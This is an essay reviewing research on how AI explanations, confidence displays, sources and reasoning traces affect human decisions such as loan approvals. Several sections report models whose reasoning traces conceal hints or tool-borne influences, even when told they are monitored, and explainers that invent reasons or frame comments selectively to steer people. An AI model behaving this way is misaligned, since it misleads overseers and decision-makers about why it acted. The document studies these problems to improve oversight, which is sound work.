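When the decision model is itself a language model, developers who want feature attributions need to compute them rather than ask the model which features mattered. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared such self-reports with SHAP values on financial data and found that models sometimes described a feature's effect as positive when it was strongly negative. Asking for a rationale as well raised one model's average agreement with the SHAP values only from 50.0% to 57.2%. The study suggests that the models relied on feature names, much as a person might assume that anything called "critical" is bad.

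### Well-written explanations that did not help

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether explanations that report the attributions well lead to better judgements. Their decision model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received the features, the forecast, the SHAP values and the model's usual error. They then wrote at most six bullet points for a lay reader.

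The researchers judged the quality of such texts from their own earlier study, in which language models graded 660 explanations for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.29. None of these criteria measures whether a text matches the attributions, so a fluent paragraph that reversed an attribution's sign could still have scored well.

The readers in the new study were also language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged their own and each other's texts, with instructions to act as someone who knows little about machine learning. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments. The table shows the share of correct judgements in the main comparisons.

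| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| The same task, with an explanation of a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
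| Recognize corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The explanations made no significant difference to the first five results, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect. The first two rows use the same task and the same information, yet accuracy without an explanation differed by 3.3 points between them. That difference is about as large as most of the changes the explanations seemed to cause. For the task with five earlier weeks, the estimate is compatible with a small loss or a large gain.

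The clearest result came from the corrupted data. The researchers changed the previous weeks' consumption to values outside the household's normal range, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm season, and then computed new forecasts and attributions from these values. The judges wrongly accepted 70% of the corrupted forecasts without an explanation and 85% with one (p = 0.0003). Explanations also raised their acceptance of normal forecasts, from 95% to 98%.

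Lukassen and colleagues think that the explainers made misleading attributions sound sensible. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked the explainers to cover how much the reader could trust the forecast, and the only evidence it gave on this was the model's average error on normal weeks. For one ordinary week in November 2009, GPT-4o reported the main attributions correctly, then wrote that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" within 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was off by 33. A designer could leave such advice out of the explanation and have separate software flag unusual data, as the researchers suggest.

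They also conclude that explanations raise confidence whatever they contain. On a five-point scale, the judges' confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one about a different week. The difference between the two explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but so could the difference between the wrong explanation and none (p = 0.051). The conclusion may be right, but it needs better evidence, preferably from human judges.

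The experiments don't test Ajwani and colleagues' proposal directly. In the main comparisons, the judges already had the SHAP values, so the experiments tested whether prose adds anything to a table of numbers. A direct test would show two groups of loan officers the same score, but give one group a black-box explanation and the other an explanation written from the attributions.

### Describing activations in words

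Attributions show which inputs mattered, but not what the model did with them. Activations, the values that a neural network's internal units take as it processes a case, could in principle show that. A language model that reads loan applications might combine an address change and a new phone number into something like "this person may be hard to trace", which neither input reveals by itself.

An explainer would have to translate long lists of such values into words. In their 2024 proposal, Ajwani and colleagues conceded that language models still struggled to summarize the activity of individual units, perhaps because single units are too fine-grained to have a simple meaning. They argued that developers should pass on the internal values anyway. This advice is hard to follow safely if the explainer can't interpret the values, because it may guess, as a black-box explainer does. Their concession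 was also about the models of that time, so it is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

A description of a unit needs a different check from a description of an attribution, because no table lists the unit's correct meaning. Suppose an explainer describes a unit as "applicant is hard to trace". One test is to ask someone who hasn't seen the unit's values to predict from the description how active the unit will be on new applications. If they predict well, the description captures what the unit responds to.

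The unit may still have no influence on the score, so the developer also has to change its value and run the model again. If the unit contributes to this applicant's 57% predicted risk, lowering its activity should lower that figure. If the score doesn't change, the explanation given to the officer shouldn't mention traceability, even if the description passed the first test. This second test requires changing the model's internal values, which a bank can rarely do when it uses a model through a commercial service.

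### What the signals cost

Exact attributions take a lot of computation for many models. SHAP uses every combination of features, and Pratama and Tseng's 17 inputs have 131,072 combinations. A faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees, but their system also included neural networks, so they had to estimate the values from samples.

Attribution methods can also disagree. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of a case. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. An explainer could write two quite different paragraphs from these lists, and each would pass every check against the list it came from.

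The researchers averaged the two methods and passed on the four largest results. By SHAP's measure, the top four features carry only 72.3% of the total attribution for a typical applicant, so passing on four leaves out more than a quarter. The researchers also warn that the direction of some features is unstable. For example, income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This is less of a problem when explaining a single decision, because the explanation only needs the direction for that applicant, and a high income may matter differently for a small loan and a very large one.

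Giving the explainer more of a person's file can create new errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues included students' health in the prompt and stated that the decision model had not used it. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned it in 27.9% of explanations for students in poor health, and claimed in nearly half of these mentions that it affected the outcome. Claude used such details more cautiously, but it assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that their race or gender had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. These assurances took up part of the 250-word limit, and non-white applicants' explanations covered about half as many additional features as when the prompt left out race.

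A bank that supplies real attributions can truthfully tell its officers that the explanations come from the model's own calculations. Officers then have a good reason to trust the explanations more, which makes the remaining errors more harmful. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation would. They recommend a fixed output structure and a verification step. Verification can confirm only that the text matches the signals. If the address change was a clerical error, a paragraph that correctly names it as the main reason for the score will pass every check, and the applicant will still be refused unless the officer looks into the change.

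## Showing intermediate signals to the person who decides

A bank could also show the loan officer some of the signals. A signal helps her only if it differs between right and wrong recommendations, she notices the difference, and she can act on it.

### Calibrated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system reports 60% confidence on 50 loan files and 90% on another 50. It is calibrated if it gets 30 of the first 50 right and 45 of the rest. If it gets only 25 and 40 right, it is overconfident by 10 points in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, ignoring their direction and weighting each group by its size:

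calibration error = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |confidence − accuracy|

The calibration error here is 0.10. But a system with no calibration error can still be useless for sorting files. If it reported 75% confidence on all 100 files and got 75 right, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its scores wouldn't help the officer tell which 25 were wrong. She also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system that always reports 75% has an AUC of 0.5, and the calibrated one with two confidence levels has an AUC of 0.70.

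An officer who judges 70% of files correctly by herself could use those two levels. If she followed the system on the 90% files and decided the others alone, she would be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% if she always followed it. But if she is right on only half of the others, she would do better to follow the system on those too, so knowing its confidence would not help her.

### What readers infer from an explanation

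Chatbots rarely display a confidence figure, so people have to guess it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people guess. The 301 participants saw a question and a language model's explanation, but no confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

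| Model and questions | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers received very little of this information. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers picked questions spread evenly across the models' confidence levels, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no way of knowing that.

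Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed, confident explanations. Alternatively, once a model has generated an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths, stating that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54) than people who read one sentence of about nine words (0.57).

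Matching the wording to the model's actual confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. However, no participant used a system that consistently matched them. The wording varied independently of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. People using a system with reliably matched wording might learn to pay more attention to it. UC Irvine's announcement (2025) suggests that developers can train models to convey uncertainty this way, but the experiment changed only the prompts.

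Better estimates of the model's accuracy did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the loan officer with the doubtful files, they couldn't do better than the model. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result for older classifiers, where confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated without making their decisions more accurate. Unlike a quiz participant, a loan officer can phone the employer or ask for another document. Displayed confidence is probably most useful when a low figure prompts the officer to take a step like that.

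### Reasons for doubt

The officer can't tell from a figure of 60% which step to take. The system might be unsure because the payslip and the bank statement show different incomes, because the file has no employment record, or because it has seen few applicants like this one. She could resolve the difference in incomes with a phone call and request the missing record. If the system has seen few similar applicants, she has reason to rely more on her own judgment. With an uncertainty explanation, she would know which of these reasons applies.

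*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should give reasons for their uncertainty, but points out that researchers still struggle to explain models' predictions, and that explaining uncertainty adds to the difficulty. It suggests that a separate module could identify the reasons and the model could put them into words.

An example from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen without such a module. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model made up a reason for doubt, much as a black-box explainer makes up a reason for an answer. An officer who read an invented doubt about a payslip would make an unnecessary phone call and might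 reject a correct recommendation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, collects six papers on several forms of explanation, including one on the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun judges explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility and utility, which means helping the reader achieve a goal, such as deciding more accurately.

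Its discussion of highlighting is relevant to the loan file. Many tools mark the individual words that most influenced a prediction, which in Sun's fact-checking example could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Marking words separately doesn't show that the name in the claim matters because it matches the name in the evidence, so other methods score pairs or groups of words. Showing these links is even more important when the details conflict. If software highlights only the income on the payslip, the officer sees nothing odd, but if it links that figure to the lower income on the bank statement, she can see the reason for the doubt.

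### Sources and contradictions

Sources let the reader check an answer against something the model didn't write. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links, some with both, and some with neither. The last column combines the results for right and wrong answers.

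| What people saw | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

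People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw only sources, but they also accepted fewer right answers than when they saw both sources and an explanation. If these rates held in other settings, showing both would be better once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Adding sources to an existing explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones.

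These links all worked and led to relevant, mostly accurate pages, so many of the wrong answers came with evidence against them. By contrast, a loan system that misjudges an applicant because of an outdated address in its records would cite that same record, and checking it would only reassure the officer. Sources can also lend credibility to an answer even if no one reads them. Several participants wrote that links made Theta more believable, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking links. Invented or broken links could add credibility in the same way.

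Contradictions within an explanation are another sign of error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

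Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer whose explanation contradicted itself. The paper's introduction also claims that people overrelied less than they did with no explanation, but people accepted about 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, and the difference of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, whose answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject one.

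Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems worth trying for loan files, where many of the facts are numbers that software can compare. But a more consistent explainer won't necessarily be right more often, so the officer could conclude little from the absence of a warning.

### Reasoning traces and summaries

Three different kinds of text can appear under a heading such as "reasoning". The first is the raw trace. The second is a provider's summary of the trace, which a different model may have written. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4o-mini summarized DeepSeek R1's traces. The third is a step-by-step explanation written on request after the answer, which may have no connection to the trace.

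Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its replies as at least partly a record of how it had reached its answers, in several cases because the replies had numbered steps or cited sources. By contrast, participants in a study by Palod and colleagues rated traces and summaries as the least helpful formats for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

Researchers often test traces by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. When Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

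In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made the models more likely to mention them. The judging also differed, and that alone can change the results a great deal. One hint stated that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. A method that relied mainly on keywords counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging this hint, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint,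 counted only 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as the result of independent work.

The kind of hint also mattered. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of the hints from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The second kind of influence is more likely in a bank, where a model that sees an earlier refusal in the file could repeat it and give other reasons for the decision.

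Users who read only the final answer see even less. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, an officer who never opens the trace would miss most of these disclosures. A summary could omit them too, since a hint is often only one sentence of a long trace.

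In a loan system, an influence on the model is more likely to come from a retrieved document than from the officer's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested both sources on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a question of opinion and information about the user's leaning, placed either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

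The researchers then counted how often the trace recorded a decision to adapt to the user's leaning, among answers that matched it. For every model, the rate was lower when the information came from a tool and when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

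Some of these answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the trace to disclose. Each question had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of the answers in each condition matched the user's. The researchers reduced this problem by including a case only if the model hadn't taken a firm position without the information, but they acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish what caused an answer.

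They also asked two language models to detect from the transcripts whether an answer had adapted to the user. The trace clearly helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the information had been in the user's message. A human reader would probably find the influence of a retrieved email at least as hard to spot.

A more general test is to change the trace itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer only through the trace. Suppose the main sign of risk in a trace is the applicant's recent move. A developer could edit that step, replacing the move with ten years at the same address, and let the model continue. If the model still answers "high risk" with the same confidence, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

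The loan officer also needs to know whether the reasoning is sound. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the validity of the trace as a separate question. A trace may faithfully record a bad argument, such as inferring money trouble from a renamed street. The officer can catch it if she can check each step against the file, but a hidden influence is harder to catch because nothing in the trace looks wrong.

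### When more information hides mistakes

Showing all of these signals together could lead to worse decisions. The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. People busy following a calculation may not check whether the apartment itself is unusual.

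Two experiments with language models offer some related evidence. In one, by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident but no more discerning. In the other, by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations led judges to accept more corrupted forecasts, but the judges were language models, so the result may not apply to people. Neither experiment tested what a designer would most want to know, which is how the number of signals on the screen affects decisions.

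Raw traces are the clearest example of a signal that takes too long to read. In Young's experiment, the typical trace for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 to 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. At three words for every four tokens and 240 words a minute, reading one takes about two and a half to twelve minutes. An officer with 40 files a day would need about eight hours to read the longest traces. Young also found no consistent relationship between trace length and acknowledgment of hints, so a longer trace isn't a more honest one.

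### What to show first

A layered display puts a few signals on the first screen and the rest behind a link or button. This limits overload, but it suits only signals that most people can do without, because many people never open the rest. Kim and colleagues recorded every click on a source. Each of their 308 participants had four chances to open sources, but 189 never opened one, and only 45 opened at least one every time. Kornowicz's participants also made little use of evidence placed behind buttons.

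Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people in person, who checked sources in 63.8% of the cases where they had any, compared with 25.8% online. These participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and in one part of the session they were given suggested prompts for requesting sources. A bank that tests a new display by watching officers use it could therefore greatly overestimate how often they will open the extra layer at their desks.

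When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still accepted its answer 63% of the time. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them, and they took about twice as long over the questions. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may explain only part of this difference. Even if it explains all of it, about a quarter of people opened a source, so a 13-point gain for them would raise overall accuracy on these questions by about 3 points.

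Explanations may discourage people from checking sources. Participants opened sources in 25.0% of cases with an explanation and 28.2% without one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. A bank could also show the relevant record on the first screen, so that checking it doesn't require a click. Software should copy the passage directly, because an explainer that paraphrased it could reintroduce selective framing.

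For the applicant with the address change, the first screen could give the main reason for the score in one sentence and show the old and new addresses from the file beside it. An officer who sees the same house number and postcode under two street names may realize that the applicant didn't move. If the screen showed only "recent address change: +22 points" and kept the addresses behind a button, most officers would probably never see them. The first screen should also show any warning about contradictory documents or unusual data, because few applicants benefit from a warning that three in four people never open.

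The interface can keep the full table of attributions behind a button for an officer who already has a question about the score. Raw traces are more useful to someone who reviews past decisions, because a reviewer can search thousands of them at once. If the model often repeats earlier refusals, a search for traces that mention a previous decision might reveal this. Comparing scores with and without the earlier refusal in the file would be more reliable, since it also catches cases where the trace doesn't mention the refusal.

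## Choosing and testing safeguards for a given decision

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave a lender worse off. For example, two-sided explanations seem to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but a lender with an accurate system may lose more than it gains if its officers also reject correct advice. Five facts about the decision help narrow the choice of safeguard, and a pilot can test the remaining options.

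### Five facts about the decision

| Fact | How to find it | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system is right | Score it on past files with known outcomes | High accuracy favors showing the recommendation, low accuracy favors withholding it |
| How often the officer is right alone | Have officers judge the same files without the system | An accurate officer favors withholding or delaying the recommendation |
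| Whether she can check the explanation | Time her checking explanations and deciding unaided | Quick checks favor an explanation with its evidence beside it, slow ones favor an opposing case or no explanation |
| What each error costs | Estimate the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and from rejecting a right one | Costly acceptances favor an opposing case or a withheld recommendation, costly rejections favor the recommendation alone |
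| How much time she has | Count her files per day | Little time favors a short display, with more detail only on doubtful files |

Giving the explainer intermediate signals suits almost any combination of these facts, because it adds nothing to what the officer has to read. A bank that can get the attributions should pass them to the explainer and have software check the explanation, whichever display it chooses.

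The bank should first compare the officers' accuracy when they work alone with the system's. If the officers are clearly more accurate, it should withhold the recommendation or delay it until they have decided. If the system is clearly more accurate, withholding its answer wastes that accuracy, and the bank needs to know what the officers add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who double-count evidence they share with the AI. In that model, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person making the final decision. If the two have almost the same information, the AI does better alone as soon as it is better than the person. An officer who only rereads the file has little information the system lacks, but phoning the employer can provide some.

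People rarely check an explanation when checking takes too much work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in chatbot conversations, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. If a bank's officers need four minutes to decide a file alone and six to check the explanation, the bank should expect few of them to check.

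The facts often conflict. A tight schedule is a reason to avoid nearly every safeguard that adds reading, even when wrong acceptances are expensive. In that case, the bank can use the longer display only for doubtful files. If the display adds two minutes per file, an officer who handles 40 files a day would spend an extra 80 minutes using it for all of them, but only 16 minutes using it for eight doubtful ones.

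Another conflict arises when the system is accurate but its explanations are hard to check. A one-sided explanation would probably raise acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations. If the bank wants higher acceptance, telling officers how often the system has been right would be more honest.

Making officers decide first is not a safe default either. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three ways of making people think before accepting advice failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants. The measures were least effective for people who dislike effortful thinking.

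### Weighing the two errors

When an accurate system meets a high cost of wrong acceptances, the bank can calculate which option is cheaper. Suppose that rejecting a right recommendation costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs *k*. With *p*, *a* and *b* as before, the expected cost per file is

cost = p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b·k

As an illustration, the table applies Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates for exam answers to a system that is right 90% of the time. With two-sided explanations, *a* was 67.7% and *b* was 46.9%. With one-sided explanations, *a* was 74.0% and *b* was 58.0%.

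| Option | Expected cost | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explanation | 0.291 + 0.047*k* | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.234 + 0.058*k* | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Accept everything | 0.1*k* | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Reject everything | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Two-sided explanations are the cheapest of these options only if *k* is between about 5.5 and 13. The bank would do better to accept every recommendation if *k* is below that range, and to reject every recommendation if *k* is above it. One-sided explanations are never the cheapest option.

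The range depends heavily on the system's accuracy. People who accept at rates *a* and *b* cost less than both fixed rules only if

p/(1 − p) · (1 − a)/(1 − b) < k < p/(1 − p) · a/b

For two-sided explanations, this gives a range of 2.4 to 5.8 when the system is right 80% of the time, 12 to 27 at 95%, and 60 to 143 at 99%. The officer's judgment is worth having when *k* is fairly close to the odds that the system is right. When *k* is further from those odds, one kind of error outweighs the other so much in total that a fixed rule does better than she does.

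A lender needs one *k* for approvals and another for refusals. Suppose it loses $8,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan. If the system recommends approval, accepting a wrong recommendation costs $8,000 and rejecting a right one costs $1,000, so *k* is 8. If it recommends refusal, the costs swap and *k* is 1/8. The 1/8 includes only the lender's losses, and a wrongly refused applicant may lose far more than the lender does. The system's accuracy will also differ between approvals and refusals. Because most borrowers repay, it could be right on 95% of its approvals and only half of its refusals.

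*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers should guard against overreliance first, because someone who follows a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. This reasoning holds only when rejecting the advice is the cautious choice. It fails, for example, when a nurse ignores a correct warning and gives an overdose.

The thresholds of 5.5 and 13 are much less certain than they look, because the acceptance rates come from small samples. If the true *b* for two-sided explanations were 5 points higher, one-sided explanations would be the best choice for *k* between 5.6 and 9.3, and two-sided ones would be best only from 9.3 to about 12.

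The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right half the time, apply to a system that is right 90% of the time. They probably don't apply exactly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that people use an AI less after seeing it make more errors, especially on easy tasks. Officers with a more accurate system might therefore accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. If all four rates rose by 15 points, the range of *k* for which two-sided explanations are the best choice would change only a little, to between about 5 and 12. A change in the difference between the formats' acceptance rates would matter more.

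Adding full reasoning traces to the comparison also changes the answer. Readers of full traces accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, doing better on both measures than readers of one-sided explanations. At 90% accuracy, traces would have the lowest expected loss for *k* between about 4.9 and 9.3, and two-sided explanations only for *k* between about 9.3 and 13. But the calculation leaves out reading time, and a trace can take several minutes to read.

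Once the costs are in dollars, reading time is easy to include. Palod and colleagues allowed 250 words for a one-sided explanation and 250 for each side of a two-sided one, so the second side takes about a minute to read. When *k* is 8, the second side saves 0.032 units per file. If a unit is $1,000, the saving is $32, which is easily more than a minute of the reader's time costs. If a unit is $20, the saving is 64 cents, which probably doesn't cover that cost.

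### Choosing which files people see

The bank can also ask which files need an officer at all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to estimate the best division of work between people and an AI. They found that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident, and people should decide the rest with access to its prediction. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so having them review those cases added little scrutiny. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment.

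When fact-checkers handled only the uncertain cases, showing them the prediction added negligible benefit. If the same held for loans, choosing which files go to a loan officer would matter more than choosing what she reads about them. But fact-checkers, unlike loan officers, had no applicant to phone, and the law may require a person to take part even in the confident cases.

This arrangement depends on the system's confidence being reliable. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts evaluate a sample of AI answers and using the results to set a rule for which answers go out directly and which go to a person. The rule is meant to automate as much as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers that go out. A modest sample can be enough. If experts check 150 randomly chosen files from the confident group and find no errors, the bank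 can be about 95% sure that the group's error rate is below 2%.

### A second person instead of an explanation

In another design, the AI gives no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good, so a fluent explanation cannot mislead anyone.

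The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The independent procedure was more accurate on every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also beat advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three, so the abstract's phrase "almost all cases" somewhat overstates the result. All three losses were in spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time and made poor tiebreakers.

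The independent procedure's gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases, while an independent tiebreaker chose that answer in 71%. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own right answer in 80% of disagreements, while the tiebreaker chose the right answer in 47%. Overall, the independent procedure was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong.

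The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the procedure was more accurate on average. But on these figures, ordinary advice is better when accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it is for a lender whose *k* is 8.

The procedure can also be less accurate than the AI alone. If all the errors are independent and each person is right with probability *h*, it beats the AI only when

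(h/(1 − h))² > p/(1 − p)

Two officers who are each right 70% of the time could improve on a system that is up to about 84% accurate. The real limit is probably lower, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

The main expense is the extra person, who was needed to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases. For 40 loan files, that would mean 9 to 20 second readings. Berger and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from decisions that people had already made alone, so those people didn't know that a colleague might settle the case. Officers who knew this might try less hard.

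### Adapting the explanation to each case

A system can also choose what to show for each case. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *From Text to Trust* for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 and whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. A conventional classifier made the recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each feature might have led to the recommendation. These comments were black-box explanations because GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's workings.

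The comments by themselves didn't help. In an experiment with 284 people, accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly whether participants saw all the comments at once, saw them one at a time in random order, or saw only the recommendation.

The adaptive version chooses the comments in four steps:

1. A model predicts what a typical person would decide without help.
2. Software combines this prediction with the classifier's recommendation into a target decision, which should be right more often than either.
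3. Another model, trained on earlier participants' reactions, estimates which comment would do most to lead the person to the target decision.
4. The person reads that comment and agrees or disagrees with it. The system updates its estimate and chooses another comment, or stops if no further comment would help.

Li and colleagues tested adaptive comments with 844 people. Those who saw them accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw the recommendation alone, for income (*p* = 0.028) and for reoffending (*p* = 0.002), and did not reject significantly more correct ones. They also read fewer comments than people who saw them in random order, about three per income case compared with five.

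The paper reports that adaptive comments led to higher accuracy in both tasks. In the income task, they significantly beat the recommendation alone. In the reoffending task, they significantly beat the other ways of presenting comments, but the paper lists no significant gain over the recommendation alone. A follow-up gave every group about the same number of comments. Adaptive comments still led to more accurate decisions than comments in random order or ordered by feature importance, so the choice of comments evidently mattered as well as their number.

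The system works by selective framing. When its target matched the classifier's recommendation, 64% to 69% of the comments supported that recommendation, compared with 11% to 15% when the target differed. One of the comments it used most often to get people to accept a high-income prediction was that the person was male. A lender would struggle to defend showing its officers such a reason. Li and colleagues warn that someone could easily set the same system to steer people towards a harmful or biased decision.

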